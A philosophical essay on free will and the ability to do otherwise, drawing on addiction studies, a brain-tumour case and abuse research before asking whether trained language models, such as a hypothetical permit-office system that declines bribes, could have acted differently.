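The law professor Stephen Morse replied that every environment makes some choices easy and others hard, but that adversity rarely takes away a person's power to choose. He accepted that poverty and crime are correlated but denied that poverty causes crime, because some poor people obey the law and some rich people break it. This argument doesn't work, because poverty could cause crime without guaranteeing it, as smoking does with lung cancer. But Morse's examples show that poverty alone doesn't guarantee crime, which is enough to support his claim about choice.

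Delgado defends the plea by appealing to H. L. A. Hart's principle that nobody should be punished for what he did without free choice. He argues that social pressures can make it harder, and sometimes impossible, to obey the law. The correlations he cites between poverty and crime are good evidence of pressure but not of impossibility. He had earlier proposed a similar excuse for people whose captors had brainwashed them into crime, arguing that the criminal intent really belonged to the captors. Joshua Dressler objected that if brainwashed defendants lack choice and blame, someone who grew up in a ghetto might too. Delgado agreed, but took this as a reason to consider both excuses. However, the brainwashing excuse rests on the claim that the intent was not the defendant's own, while the plea based on social pressures rests on the claim that he was unable, or barely able, to control himself.

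No American jurisdiction recognized a defence based on deprivation alone when Delgado wrote, and none appears to have adopted one since. Courts give a bad childhood more weight when sentencing someone than when deciding guilt. In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), the US Supreme Court set aside the death sentence of a man who had killed at sixteen, because the trial judge had refused to consider his violent upbringing. Agule mentions Jeremy Gross, who shot and killed a store clerk during a robbery. His jury heard extensive testimony about his past and chose life in prison over the death penalty.

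Outside capital cases, American law has given less weight to a defendant's upbringing. Under a 1992 change to the federal sentencing guidelines, a disadvantaged upbringing was not a relevant reason to depart from the recommended range, though judges have had more freedom since the guidelines became advisory in 2005. England and Wales added a difficult or deprived background to their general list of mitigating factors in 2024.

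The High Court of Australia ruled in *Bugmy v The Queen* (2013) that the effects of a profoundly deprived childhood don't fade with time, so judges must give them full weight even when an offender has a long criminal record. The court added that an offender who can't control his violent impulses may be less culpable but more dangerous, which can be a reason to keep him in prison. Judges can also reduce a sentence because it was unusually hard for the offender to refrain from the crime, without deciding whether it was impossible.

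### A teacher with a brain tumour

Nobody could remove the effects of Harris's childhood to see how he would behave without them. A case that Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described in the *Archives of Neurology* in 2003 came closer to such a test. The patient was a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had begun to collect child pornography and had made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He had been interested in pornography since adolescence but reported no earlier attraction to children. A court convicted him and let him enter a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients.

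The evening before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache. A scan showed a large tumour affecting his right orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in controlling impulses. After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges went away. He completed a treatment programme and returned home about seven months later. Some months after that, his headaches returned and he started secretly collecting pornography again. Another scan showed that the tumour had grown back, and surgeons operated again.

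His behaviour changed with the tumour more than once, so the tumour was very likely a cause. It is less clear that he was unable to refrain. He hid what he was doing because he knew that other people would find it unacceptable, so he could still respond to some reasons, including the risk of being caught. He also said that the pursuit of pleasure had overridden his restraint, which could mean either that he had no control over the urges or that he had some control and failed to use it.

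Many people would excuse the teacher more readily than Harris. The teacher had lived for decades without these urges and lost them after surgery, so they seem foreign to him, whereas Harris had no earlier adult character to recover. This is a reason to think the teacher's acts were less his own, but it doesn't show that he had fewer options than Harris. If Harris's brain damage weakened his self-control as much as the tumour weakened the teacher's, refraining was just as hard for Harris, even if it had been hard all his life.

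### How often abuse leads to crime

A single case can't show how often a certain kind of childhood leads to violence. Cathy Spatz Widom's *The Cycle of Violence* (1989) began the best-known study of this question. Widom used court records from the American Midwest to identify 908 children who had suffered abuse or neglect between 1967 and 1971, when they were 11 or younger. She compared them with 667 children who had no such record, matched for age, sex, race and approximate social class. Widom and Michael Maxfield published an update in 2001, when the participants were about 32 on average.

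| Type of arrest | Abused or neglected children | Matched comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Any arrest as a juvenile | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| Any arrest as an adult | 41.6% | 32.5% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 18.1% | 13.9% |

Abuse and neglect therefore raised the rate of arrest for violence by about 30 per cent (18.1 ÷ 13.9 = 1.30). But 81.9 per cent of the abused or neglected children, about 744 people, had no arrest for a violent crime, while about 93 people in the comparison group had one. So a childhood of this broad kind is neither sufficient nor necessary for such an arrest.

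If the two groups were otherwise alike, we would expect 13.9 per cent of the abused children to have been arrested for violence even without the abuse. The actual rate was 18.1 per cent, and the difference of 4.2 percentage points is less than a quarter of that. On these figures alone, a lawyer who said that his client would never have become violent without the abuse would probably be wrong. Abuse may still have contributed to some of the other cases, for instance by making a violent man more violent.

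Arrest records miss people who commit violence without getting caught, and some children in the comparison group probably suffered abuse that no court recorded. A lawyer could also object that the category is too broad, because it groups mildly neglected children with children whose lives were as bad as Harris's. A narrower category might well have a higher arrest rate. But as with the clerk's upbringing, a history detailed enough to make the outcome certain would probably have to include much more than childhood, such as what the offender drank that evening and who insulted him.

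The fact that 744 people had no such arrest doesn't prove that the others could have refrained either. Abuse may have damaged self-control in only some of the children. To find out, we would need to know how particular people behave when their reasons for refraining change.

### Heroin in Vietnam and vouchers in Vermont

Researchers can study this in addiction because an addict's disposition to take a drug is strong and has a known cause. She also faces the choice repeatedly, sometimes with different reasons to abstain. If she were like the man who can't touch red candy, changing those reasons would not change whether she takes the drug.

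In the early 1970s Lee Robins led a study of US Army enlisted men who had left Vietnam in September 1971. About 20 per cent of them reported having been addicted to narcotics there. Around half of these men used narcotics again at home, but only about 5 per cent were addicted during their first year back. About 12 per cent relapsed into addiction within three years. Most of these men had received no treatment.

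Robins's results are strong evidence against the view, held by many people at the time, that heroin addiction was almost impossible to escape. But the men's circumstances had also changed a great deal when they came home. In Vietnam, heroin had been cheap, pure and easy to get, and the men had been far from their families and often bored or frightened. The fact that a man stopped using heroin at home therefore doesn't show that he could have stopped while he was in Vietnam.

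The men's behaviour just before they left Vietnam is more informative on this point. The Army tested their urine and delayed the departure of anyone who tested positive. Only about 10 per cent did, although twice as many said they had been addicted. Some had stopped earlier for other reasons, but others seem to have stopped because they knew about the test and wanted to go home, even though they were still in Vietnam and the drug was still cheap.

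In a trial published in 1994, Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested incentives at a clinic in Vermont. They randomly assigned 40 people dependent on cocaine to counselling alone or to counselling plus vouchers for clean urine samples. The first clean sample earned $2.50, and each consecutive one after that earned $1.25 more than the last, with a bonus for every three in a row. A sample that contained cocaine set the value back to $2.50. Over twelve weeks a patient who never used cocaine could earn $997.50, which the staff spent for the patient on things like sports equipment. In the voucher group, 75 per cent of patients completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The longest unbroken stretch without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group.

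Later reviews support this finding, but they also show that much of the benefit fades after the rewards stop. Bolívar and colleagues (2021) reviewed trials among people taking medication for opioid addiction and found that incentives increased abstinence from stimulants by about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. A meta-analysis of 23 trials by Ginley and colleagues (2021) measured abstinence after the rewards had stopped, typically about six months later. The odds of abstinence were still 1.22 times as high among people who had received incentives as among those who had not.

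### Does responding to a reward show that one could have stopped?

Some philosophers and psychologists argue from such results that addicts can abstain. The psychologist Gene Heyman, for example, calls addiction a disorder of choice. If a patient turns down cocaine for a few dollars, the drug wasn't irresistible, and it is hard to see why she couldn't also have turned it down for the sake of her job or her children. Fischer and Ravizza defend a general principle that supports this reasoning. They think if an agent's way of making decisions would lead her to act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise, that way of making decisions can respond to any such reason.

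Mele gives the counterexample of a man with severe agoraphobia who hasn't left his house for years and can't bring himself to attend his daughter's wedding next door. He would run outside if the house were on fire, but it seems wrong to conclude that he could have gone to the wedding. Perhaps the fire would give him a strength he doesn't ordinarily have, or perhaps only a greater fear can overcome his fear of leaving the house. Similarly, an addict might be able to respond to a voucher she will receive this afternoon but not to the thought of her health in twenty years.

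The size of the incentive matters here, and $2.50 is a much weaker incentive than a fire. Smith, in *Gary Watson*, offers a possible explanation. He holds that someone who fails to use a capacity differs from someone who lacks it because the first person would succeed in situations closer to the actual one. How close a situation is depends on the powers of self-control she already has, such as her ability to direct her attention or imagine the consequences. If the voucher works by prompting a patient to use these powers, she probably had the capacity to abstain without it. If it works by giving her a new desire strong enough to outweigh her craving, its success is weaker evidence of what she could have done before.

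Watson had earlier doubted that lacking self-control differs from having it but failing to use it. He asked what explains a patient's failure to resist if she was able to, knew she should, and hadn't changed her mind. Smith answers that her reasons may not explain it any further, because she was being irrational. This seems a fair reply, but we still can't tell from one relapse whether she was able to resist.

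The averages also hide differences between patients. In the voucher group, everyone might have managed about twelve weeks without cocaine, or half might have managed nearly all 24 and the rest almost none. In the second case, the result would be good evidence that half the patients could abstain, but no evidence that the rest could. Even a patient who kept relapsing might have abstained if offered a larger reward or help with housing.

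The evidence is therefore strong against the claim that addiction in general leaves people no option but to use the drug, but weaker on whether a particular person could have abstained on a particular night. Suppose a patient stays clean on Monday and uses cocaine on Tuesday, with a voucher on offer both times. We can't conclude that she was able to stay clean on Tuesday, because she may have been more tired or have met an old friend who was selling. The teacher with the tumour was also in a different situation after his first operation, because by then he had a conviction, a diagnosis and a family who knew what he had done. Researchers can match children by age and class, and can offer the same patient a voucher every week, but they can't return her to Tuesday night with the same memories and craving to see whether she does something else.

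## Philosophical arguments about trained AI systems

The engineers who train an AI system intend to give it certain dispositions, and they often succeed, whereas nobody intended to give the patients in Vermont a craving for cocaine. Some philosophers think a system trained this way has no choice about what it does. Others think it may have choices, but that they are not really its own.

Suppose the permit office puts an AI system in charge of the queue. A contractor adds a note to his application, promising to place a large order with the system's developer if the system moves him to the front. The system declines, as its developer trained it to do. Could it have accepted the offer?

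### How a language model gets its dispositions

The office's system is a language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) describes how engineers train neural networks in general. The engineers set the numbers at random, show the network randomly chosen batches of data, and adjust the numbers after each batch to reduce the network's error. In a language model's *pretraining*, the data are an enormous quantity of text, and the error measures how badly the network predicted the next word. A pretrained model can continue a letter that accepts a bribe as well as one that refuses it. Engineers then train it further on the behaviour they prefer. For example, people compare two answers to the same request,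 and the engineers adjust the numbers to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

A programmer could instead have written an explicit rule that rejects any application containing the word "payment". Anyone who read the rule would know exactly what it does, including that it rejects honest applicants who mention their payment of the fee. The language model has no such rule. Its disposition to decline bribes depends on many numbers that nobody chose individually. It may cover kinds of bribe that the engineers never thought of and fail on some that they did.

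Søgaard and Stamatiou infer that developers can't foresee what their networks will do. Training finds one of possibly billions of settings of the network's weights that are better than their neighbours but not the best possible, and nobody understands any of these settings in detail. This is a good reason to doubt that a developer could predict the wording of a particular refusal, but a weaker reason to doubt that she could predict the refusal itself. Søgaard and Stamatiou call an event foreseeable if most people would consider it highly probable under the circumstances. If a model has declined 990 of 1,000 bribes in testing, most people would expect it to decline a similar one.

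### The objection from programming

According to one argument, the model could not have accepted because engineers programmed it to decline, and a system programmed to do one thing has no other option.

Maier accepts this argument for a pocket calculator, which follows a simple procedure and answers 8 when someone enters 4 + 4. He rejects it for systems like AlphaZero, a Google program that can beat any human player at chess and go. AlphaZero's neural networks acquired their patterns through training, and nothing in the system corresponds to the calculator's simple procedure. An objector could insist that AlphaZero is still programmed in a broad sense, because it is a product of code. Maier replies that people are probably programmed in this sense too, because their brains process information in ways they can't observe. If this doesn't deprive people of free will, it needn't deprive a sophisticated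 AI system of it.

The reply shows that the objector needs a better account of programming, because the narrow sense of "programmed" doesn't describe a language model and the broad sense also describes the clerk. But Maier hasn't explained what the calculator lacks. A plausible explanation is that it has no goals that could give it a reason to prefer one answer to another. The explanation can't be that it is too reliable, since the clerk would also say 8 every time and refuses bribes almost as regularly.

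Variety in a system's answers doesn't show that it has a choice, either. A chatbot's answers vary because its software picks at random among the more likely words. Engineers can turn this randomness off, and the model will then normally give the same answer every time. It would be strange if changing this setting could give the permit model the option of taking a bribe, or remove that option.

Maier argues that AlphaZero appears to face several moves, consider them and choose one, and that we should trust this appearance unless we have a reason not to. We have such a reason with some video game characters, because their programmers may have given them only one thing to do. Following the philosopher Helen Steward, he makes the same kind of argument for free will in dolphins. A dolphin settles which route it will take, unlike a rock rolling downhill, whose path is settled by outside forces.

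Looking as if it is choosing is weaker evidence of deliberation in a language model than in a dolphin, because the dolphin did not learn to look that way by imitating people. A language model learned to predict text written mostly by people who deliberate, so it would probably produce sentences like "On the one hand, he has waited for months" whether or not it was doing anything like deliberating.

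### Three conditions for free will

List relies less on appearances. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency.* It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities.* There are different courses of action that it could take.
- *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

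List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether its behaviour is best explained by assuming that it does. As in his argument about the human sciences, he treats the success of such an explanation as evidence that the system really has these capacities.

Critics of the claim that language models have beliefs call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only produce text that fits the statistics of their training data. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, just as they help people with tasks such as working out how to get from Prague to Toronto. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode where places are and when things happened. This is evidence that the models represent the world, but an agent also needs goals.

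According to List, the condition about alternatives follows quickly from the first. To explain why the permit model left the contractor in his place, we say that it could move him up or leave him there, compared these options against its goals, and chose one. This explanation presupposes that both options were open. Investigators likewise ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. List holds that these alternatives exist at the level of the agent, so they can exist even if the underlying circuits are deterministic.

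For the model's aim of treating applicants fairly to have causal control over its refusal, two further claims must be true. The first is that the model would not have declined without this aim. The second is that, with this aim, it would also have declined in similar circumstances, for instance if the contractor had offered the developer football tickets. If the model declined only because the note contained a certain phrase, its aim did not control what it did.

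None of List's three conditions for free will concerns how a system came to have its goals. List defends this omission by rejecting the demand that an agent control its whole causal history, which nobody could meet. Judges don't ask whether a defendant controlled the formation of his character. This is a good answer to the objection that an AI model isn't free because it didn't choose its training, since people don't choose their parents either. But a historicist can agree that freedom doesn't require total control and still hold that some ways of shaping an agent take away its freedom.

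List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. The same reasoning suggests that if the permit model's values came from training and it is an agent in List's sense, it too could have accepted the bribe by acting against those values. Its training would explain why it didn't accept the bribe, but would not have made accepting it impossible.

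This conclusion depends on a questionable step from how we explain a system to what it can do. List denies free will to a simple chess computer, even though it compares moves and picks the best, because we can explain it equally well as a device that maps each position to the next one. He would grant free will to a system too complex for explanations of this kind to be practical. But a language model also maps inputs to outputs, or to probabilities of outputs, and the mapping is simply too large for anyone to follow. If researchers learned to follow it, it would be absurd to conclude that the model had lost its options. List could reply that describing the model as an agent would remain the better explanation, as psychology explains votes better than neuroscience does. He would then need a reason that doesn't also apply to the chess computer. AlphaZero is a difficult case for the same reason,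 although Maier is confident about it.

Frank Martela's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) applies the same three conditions to existing systems, including Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. Martela concludes that such agents have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from "physical free will". List regards this approach as broadly consistent with his own, but he offers a framework for answering whether AI systems have free will and doesn't claim that current ones do. He also rejects Martela's distinction because it could suggest that functional free will is an inferior kind, whereas List thinks that free will exists only at the level of agents.

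Maier and List both separate free will from consciousness and moral responsibility. List thinks great apes probably meet his conditions for free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. So even if the permit model could have accepted the bribe, it might not deserve credit for declining.

### Robots and Mele's brainwashers

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that engineers will one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They argue that these robots might still not be responsible for anything, because it matters how an agent acquires such capacities. They draw on Mele's case of two philosophers, Ann and Beth, in which brainwashers give Beth Ann's values. If Beth isn't autonomous because of this, they argue, then a robot that got its values from engineers isn't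 autonomous either.

They accept that genes and upbringing may determine what people do, and that people can be autonomous anyway. Their objection to robots therefore depends on the kind of determination involved, and for this they rely on Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Mele calls a value or desire *practically unsheddable* if an agent's own psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would enable her to get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she has such an attitude and didn't arrange this herself, the attitude is compelled and not authentically hers. Mele adds that a devil could create an agent with compelled attitudes from the start, so compulsion doesn't require overriding earlier values.

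Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a tyrannical soldier's son, who grows up with his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years, the bloodshed begins to trouble him. He goes through a long crisis, gives up most of his beliefs and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change in this way. A robot can learn, but only if engineers first give it an objective, such as a *reward function*, which scores its behaviour. Learning tends to raise that score. Hakli and Mäkelä treat this function as a desire that the robot can't shed and that shapes everything it learns afterwards.

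The argument about reward doesn't quite fit language models. Engineers use rewards to adjust a model's parameters during training, but the model the permit office uses usually receives none, so its reward function needn't be one of its desires. Hakli and Mäkelä could make the same argument about whatever values the model acquired in training, since it ordinarily can't retrain itself.

A more serious difficulty is that Hakli and Mäkelä's argument may apply to everyone. Children also begin with unchosen desires for food, comfort and company, which guide what they learn. The mercenary must already have had some concern for other people, or the bloodshed would not have troubled him, and he presumably didn't choose that concern. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that nobody designed him to start with it, because they accept Mele's view that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. They could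 say that people can shed nearly all their early values and robots can't. But they have granted robots every capacity for reflection that people have, so they would need to explain why robots can't use it to shed theirs.

Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion is about whether an act is the agent's own. Even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the permit model was unable to accept the bribe. An attitude that an agent can't shed removes an option only if she also can't act against it. Someone may be unable to stop liking sugar and still turn down cake. Similarly, Beth can't easily get rid of her new love of work, but she could have gone camping.

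Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that AI systems can be blameworthy in the *attributability* sense, which makes disapproval fitting but doesn't imply that they deserve punishment. They compare Travis, a human taxi driver, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi. Both care only about profit. At night, in a narrow lane, each finds a man lying in the road and drives over him after working out that this would be quickest and that nobody would know. Altehenger and colleagues argue that we may call Tesber ruthless, just as we may Travis, because indifference to human life explains what each of them did.

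Altehenger and colleagues answer Hakli and Mäkelä by pointing out that Travis may be ruthless because of a terrible childhood or because evil neuroscientists manipulated him. His past might make it unfair to punish him, but it wouldn't make him any less ruthless. Similarly, they argue, it doesn't matter that engineers gave Tesber its desires. This is persuasive about how we may describe Tesber, and consistent with the structuralists' view, but it leaves open whether Tesber could have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could easily have had a desire not to kill people, because its designers could have given it one, and that it would then have stopped. But it doesn't follow from the designers having that option that Tesber, with only the desire for profit, had the option of stopping.

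Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues more generally, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. Gudmunsen examines philosophers' replies to cases like that of Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote, and argues that each leaves room for responsible designed agents. A structuralist theory only requires designers to give the agent the right make-up, while a theory on which history matters also restricts how they may do so.

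### Does it matter that somebody meant it?

In an earlier doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that design usually undermines autonomy, and that it did so in every AI system engineers had built by then. Gudmunsen counts an agent as designed only if someone gave it a function that explains much of what it does. The permit model is designed in this sense, but a person whose parents altered one gene to protect her from cancer is not.

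The thesis explains why a designer would threaten an agent's autonomy if evolution does not, a question Hakli and Mäkelä leave unresolved. Frankfurt and Watson see no difference between the two, and neither does Fischer when the agent was designed from the start.

Other philosophers focus on the manipulator. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie, whom Diana created, with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie. Being another agent's creation would explain this difference if it reduces responsibility in itself. The difference can't be that Diana bypassed Ernie's ability to control his own mind, because he had no such ability when she made him.

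On Robyn Repko Waller's version of this view, as Gudmunsen reports it, someone deserves less praise or blame for an act if another agent effectively intended her to do it and brought it about, and she didn't arrange for that to happen. Gudmunsen objects to the requirement of an intention, using a variation on Diana's story. When Diana places the zygote in Mary, she foresees that this will cause Mary to do something twenty years later, but she doesn't intend it. Gudmunsen thinks Diana still manipulates Mary. The thesis is therefore that a person is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the *causal source* of her doing it, whether or not that agent intended her to do it. A causal source, an idea Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias developed, is the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to the act.

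We can test these views by imagining two permit models whose billions of numbers are identical. A developer trained one to decline bribes. The other arose when a faulty disk scrambled a useless model's numbers and, by an astonishing coincidence, made them match the first model's. Given the same note and random draws, the two models write the same reply. The table shows whether the refusal is the model's own according to each view, assuming the model has the mental capacities that view requires.

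| View | Developer trained it to decline | Disk fault produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Its own, if it wholeheartedly endorses its values | The same |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | Not its own, if it can't shed the values | The same |
| Waller | Less its own, if the developer effectively intended the refusal | No reduction |
| Gudmunsen, in the thesis | Not its own, if the developer's action is the causal source | History is no obstacle |
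| Altehenger and colleagues | Its own, if its desires explain the refusal | The same |

Whatever we conclude about whose refusal it is, the two models have the same options. Although the developer intended one model's disposition to refuse and a disk fault caused the other's, if one could have accepted the bribe, so could the other, because they would respond identically to every change in the contractor's offer.

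The intention makes little difference to ownership either, given what Gudmunsen's view implies about people. In an example from Mele, Beth acquires Ann's values by passing through an electrical field. Gudmunsen accepts that Beth is then autonomous, although she wouldn't be if the dean had arranged the field. That is hard to believe, since her own values were replaced overnight in both cases. The view also implies that the clerk's refusal of a bribe isn't her own if its causal source is her father's effort to make her honest. Gudmunsen replies that parents are the causal source of only some of what their children do, and that evolved desires, which no agent gave us, protect our autonomy in general. But then the clerk is autonomous when she acts on an evolved desire for sugar and possibly not when she refuses a bribe, even though the refusal is more clearly her own.

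A designer who tried to do what Diana does would also have less control. Søgaard and Stamatiou imagine a programmer who trains a network with 80 billion parameters because she wants it to cause a certain event decades later. She can't ensure that it will, as Diana could with Ernie, unless she can calculate how the network will respond to the data it encounters before then. A developer is therefore more like a parent than like Diana, since she can make a broad disposition likely but can't determine what the model will do on a particular afternoon thirty years later. Unlike a parent, though, she can test the model, discard it and train another.

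### Systems that want their work

Developers could create AI systems that want to serve people. Philosophers discuss this possibility mostly for artificial persons, meaning systems with the moral standing of a human being. Nobody has shown that any current system has this standing.

Steve Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2011) that creating willing servants could be permissible. In his view, a robot that loves doing laundry gets to do what it finds fulfilling, and it is no worse off because somebody gave it this love than a person whose tastes come from genes and upbringing. Mark Walker had argued in 2006 that designing artificial persons to serve us would undermine their autonomy. Adam Bales similarly argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing them as willing servants would violate their autonomy.

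Bartek Chomanski's 2019 objection is mainly about the designers. As Gudmunsen quotes him, the designers give their servants overwhelming desires to serve that make it nearly impossible for them to choose another life, and ignore the servants' ability to weigh reasons. Chomanski considers this manipulative, meaning that the designers are willing to control someone else's choices excessively. This can be a fault in the designers even if the servants are autonomous, just as a father who schemes to make his daughter take over the family shop may be manipulative even if she would have chosen it anyway. Gudmunsen thinks the servants aren't autonomous, because their case is relevantly like Ernie's.

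Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it would be wrong to create a person with as little self-respect as Klara, the artificial companion who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, even if that person were content. Klara devotes herself to a sick girl, risks damage to herself for the girl's sake and ends up in a scrapyard without resentment. Schwitzgebel thinks she gives her own interests far too little weight. In his view, persons should be ready to refuse when others treat them badly enough.

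Chomanski claims that the servants' choice of career comes down to basically one option, but his own description shows only that other lives are almost impossibly hard for them to choose, and such lives may still be open. To judge whether a willing servant like Klara can refuse, we can ask, as we did with Alan and the clerk, how its behaviour changes when its reasons change. If a laundry robot puts down the basket when a child falls into a pond, it is able to stop working, at least for a reason like that. If it would also stop because a customer had insulted it, or because it wanted to see the sea, it could refuse for its own sake but rarely wants to. If no consideration about its own interests would ever move it, it could refuse for the child's sake but perhaps not for its own, much like Mele's man with agoraphobia, whom only a fire could get out of the house.

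As with the two permit models, the source of the robot's willingness doesn't affect whether it can refuse, but it can matter to consent. Like a child, an AI system can't agree to its own design before it exists, so its consent could justify only the work that comes later. Suppose the laundry robot can refuse for its own sake and agrees to work every morning. We distrusted the clerk's signature on the audit form if someone had spent years instilling her readiness to sign in order to get it. The robot's maker instilled its willingness in much the same way, and sells the willing robot. The robot's agreement still shows that it doesn't object to the work today and might have refused if something were wrong. But it is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair, because the maker could have gotten the same answer to almost any terms.

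A language model can refuse a request by writing a sentence, which is no harder than writing a different one. But the operator can resend the request until the model agrees, and the model usually won't remember having refused. The developer can also train the next version to refuse less often. Consent counts only if a refusal makes a difference to what happens, and here the model may be able to say no each time without being able to get out of the work.

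In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude language models, which describes the character and values it hopes Claude will have and is also used in training. Anthropic writes that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes that Claude's choices can still be its own, at least in the sense that its actions and attitudes are coherent and rational and that Claude endorses them. This is close to Frankfurt's position, because it makes ownership depend on how Claude's attitudes fit together, whatever their source. A historicist like Hakli or Mäkelä would reply that training also produced the endorsement.

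Anthropic acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution is right. This is consistent with its hope that Claude's values can be Claude's own. The clerk's honesty may be fully hers even though her father also taught her to approve of honesty, which makes her approval weak evidence that he taught her well.

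The company also admits that Claude doesn't consent to its role as a human employee does, can't quit in the same way and isn't paid, and that this could be a serious ethical concern if Claude has moral standing. The constitution allows Claude to refuse tasks it finds wrong, including tasks from Anthropic, as a conscientious objector would, but asks it not to deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. Permission to refuse doesn't by itself show that Claude is able to. Anthropic also trained the conscience that would lead Claude to refuse, whereas the clerk's employer didn't form hers.

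## Tests and observations of trained models

Suppose the permit office's model has declined every bribe its developer tested it with. Training may have left it unable to accept one, or able to but very unlikely to. From the refusals alone, the developer can estimate the model's propensity to take bribes, but she can't tell whether it has the capability. To find out more, she can examine the numbers inside the model and compare it with one she trained differently.

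### When a model is able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis of human ability to models. They propose, roughly, that a model can do a task when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

A single success doesn't show that a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. With enough luck it could produce the right answer to any question, but that wouldn't mean it can do algebra. A single failure doesn't show inability either, because performance also depends on *background conditions*, such as how someone words the request, just as a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail to do so in a badly lit room.

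We might therefore say that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some background conditions. But reliable success can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing any addition. In a less obvious case, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote to make the shortcuts fail.

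Harding and Sharadin's definition is meant to exclude such cases. They count a model as able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following is reliably true across many requests: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the output succeeds. They use "trying" as shorthand for the "if" clause, without implying that the model has a will, and they leave open whether models are agents.

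They also propose a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when we alter the request in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when we alter it in a way that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The model that was told to say 57 fails the first part of the test, because it would also answer 57 if asked for 24 + 34.

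Harding and Sharadin admit that this test has limits. It can't distinguish between two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. For example, understanding a sentence and exploiting statistics about its words might produce the same outputs. For a task like translation, almost any change to the text matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. The same behaviour can also fit several explanations, so finding the best one may require looking inside the model.

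Training on human preferences teaches models to decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, this training makes a model try less often but doesn't affect whether it would succeed if it tried. If they are right, the permit model's training changed its propensity to accept bribes but not its capability to accept them.

But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no wording or setting could ever get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin recognize this problem, which is the same one raised by the man who can't touch red candy. They suggest a possible amendment, under which a model can do a task only if some action that would accomplish it is "practically available". For a model that only writes text, they measure availability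 by the total probability of the outputs that would count as the action.

Under the amendment, an action is available only to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. This has the awkward consequence that making bribe-taking rarer through training also makes the model less able to take bribes. Capability and propensity, which the original analysis kept separate, would partly merge. By the same standard, the clerk could hardly take the envelope, merely because she was so unlikely to.

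### One answer in four hundred

An action can be available to the permit model but so improbable that it is easy to miss. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score, and its software turns the scores into probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the permit model has only two possible replies to the contractor's note. Refusing has a score of 8, and complying, which means moving him to the front, has a score of 2.

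The software divides each score by a number called the *temperature*, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the result, and divides by the total for all the replies. At temperature 1, the probability of complying is

e² ÷ (e⁸ + e²) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁶) ≈ 0.0025,

or about 1 in 400. The probability that the model refuses 1,000 times in a row is about 0.08, if the software makes each draw independently. So compliance appears at least once in 1,000 samples with a probability of about 0.92.

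The developer could instead set the software to always choose the reply with the highest score. The model would then refuse every time, so she would learn nothing by repeating the test with the same note after the first refusal.

Does the model have the option of complying at the first setting but not at the second? The numbers inside the model are the same at both settings, and so is the score it gives each reply. Harding and Sharadin count the sampling method as a background condition, like the lighting in the room with the vases. On their view, changing the sampling method can't add or remove a capability.

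The answer is different for the whole system, which includes the software that picks the reply. If we hold the note, the scores and the rule of taking the top score fixed, the system can only refuse. But that is like holding the clerk's resolve fixed and concluding that she couldn't have taken the money. A different note, perhaps one describing a family about to lose its home, might raise the score for complying above the score for refusing, and the system would then comply at either setting.

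Sampling at temperature 1 is useful because it brings out a reply to which the model already gives a small probability, so the random draw isn't the source of the option. The model doesn't control the draw, any more than a person controls which way a particle swerves. The draw usually isn't truly random either, since the software computes it from a starting number. An incompatibilist who fixes that number too will find only one possible reply at either setting. So I think the two settings differ in how often the model complies, not in whether training left it able to comply.

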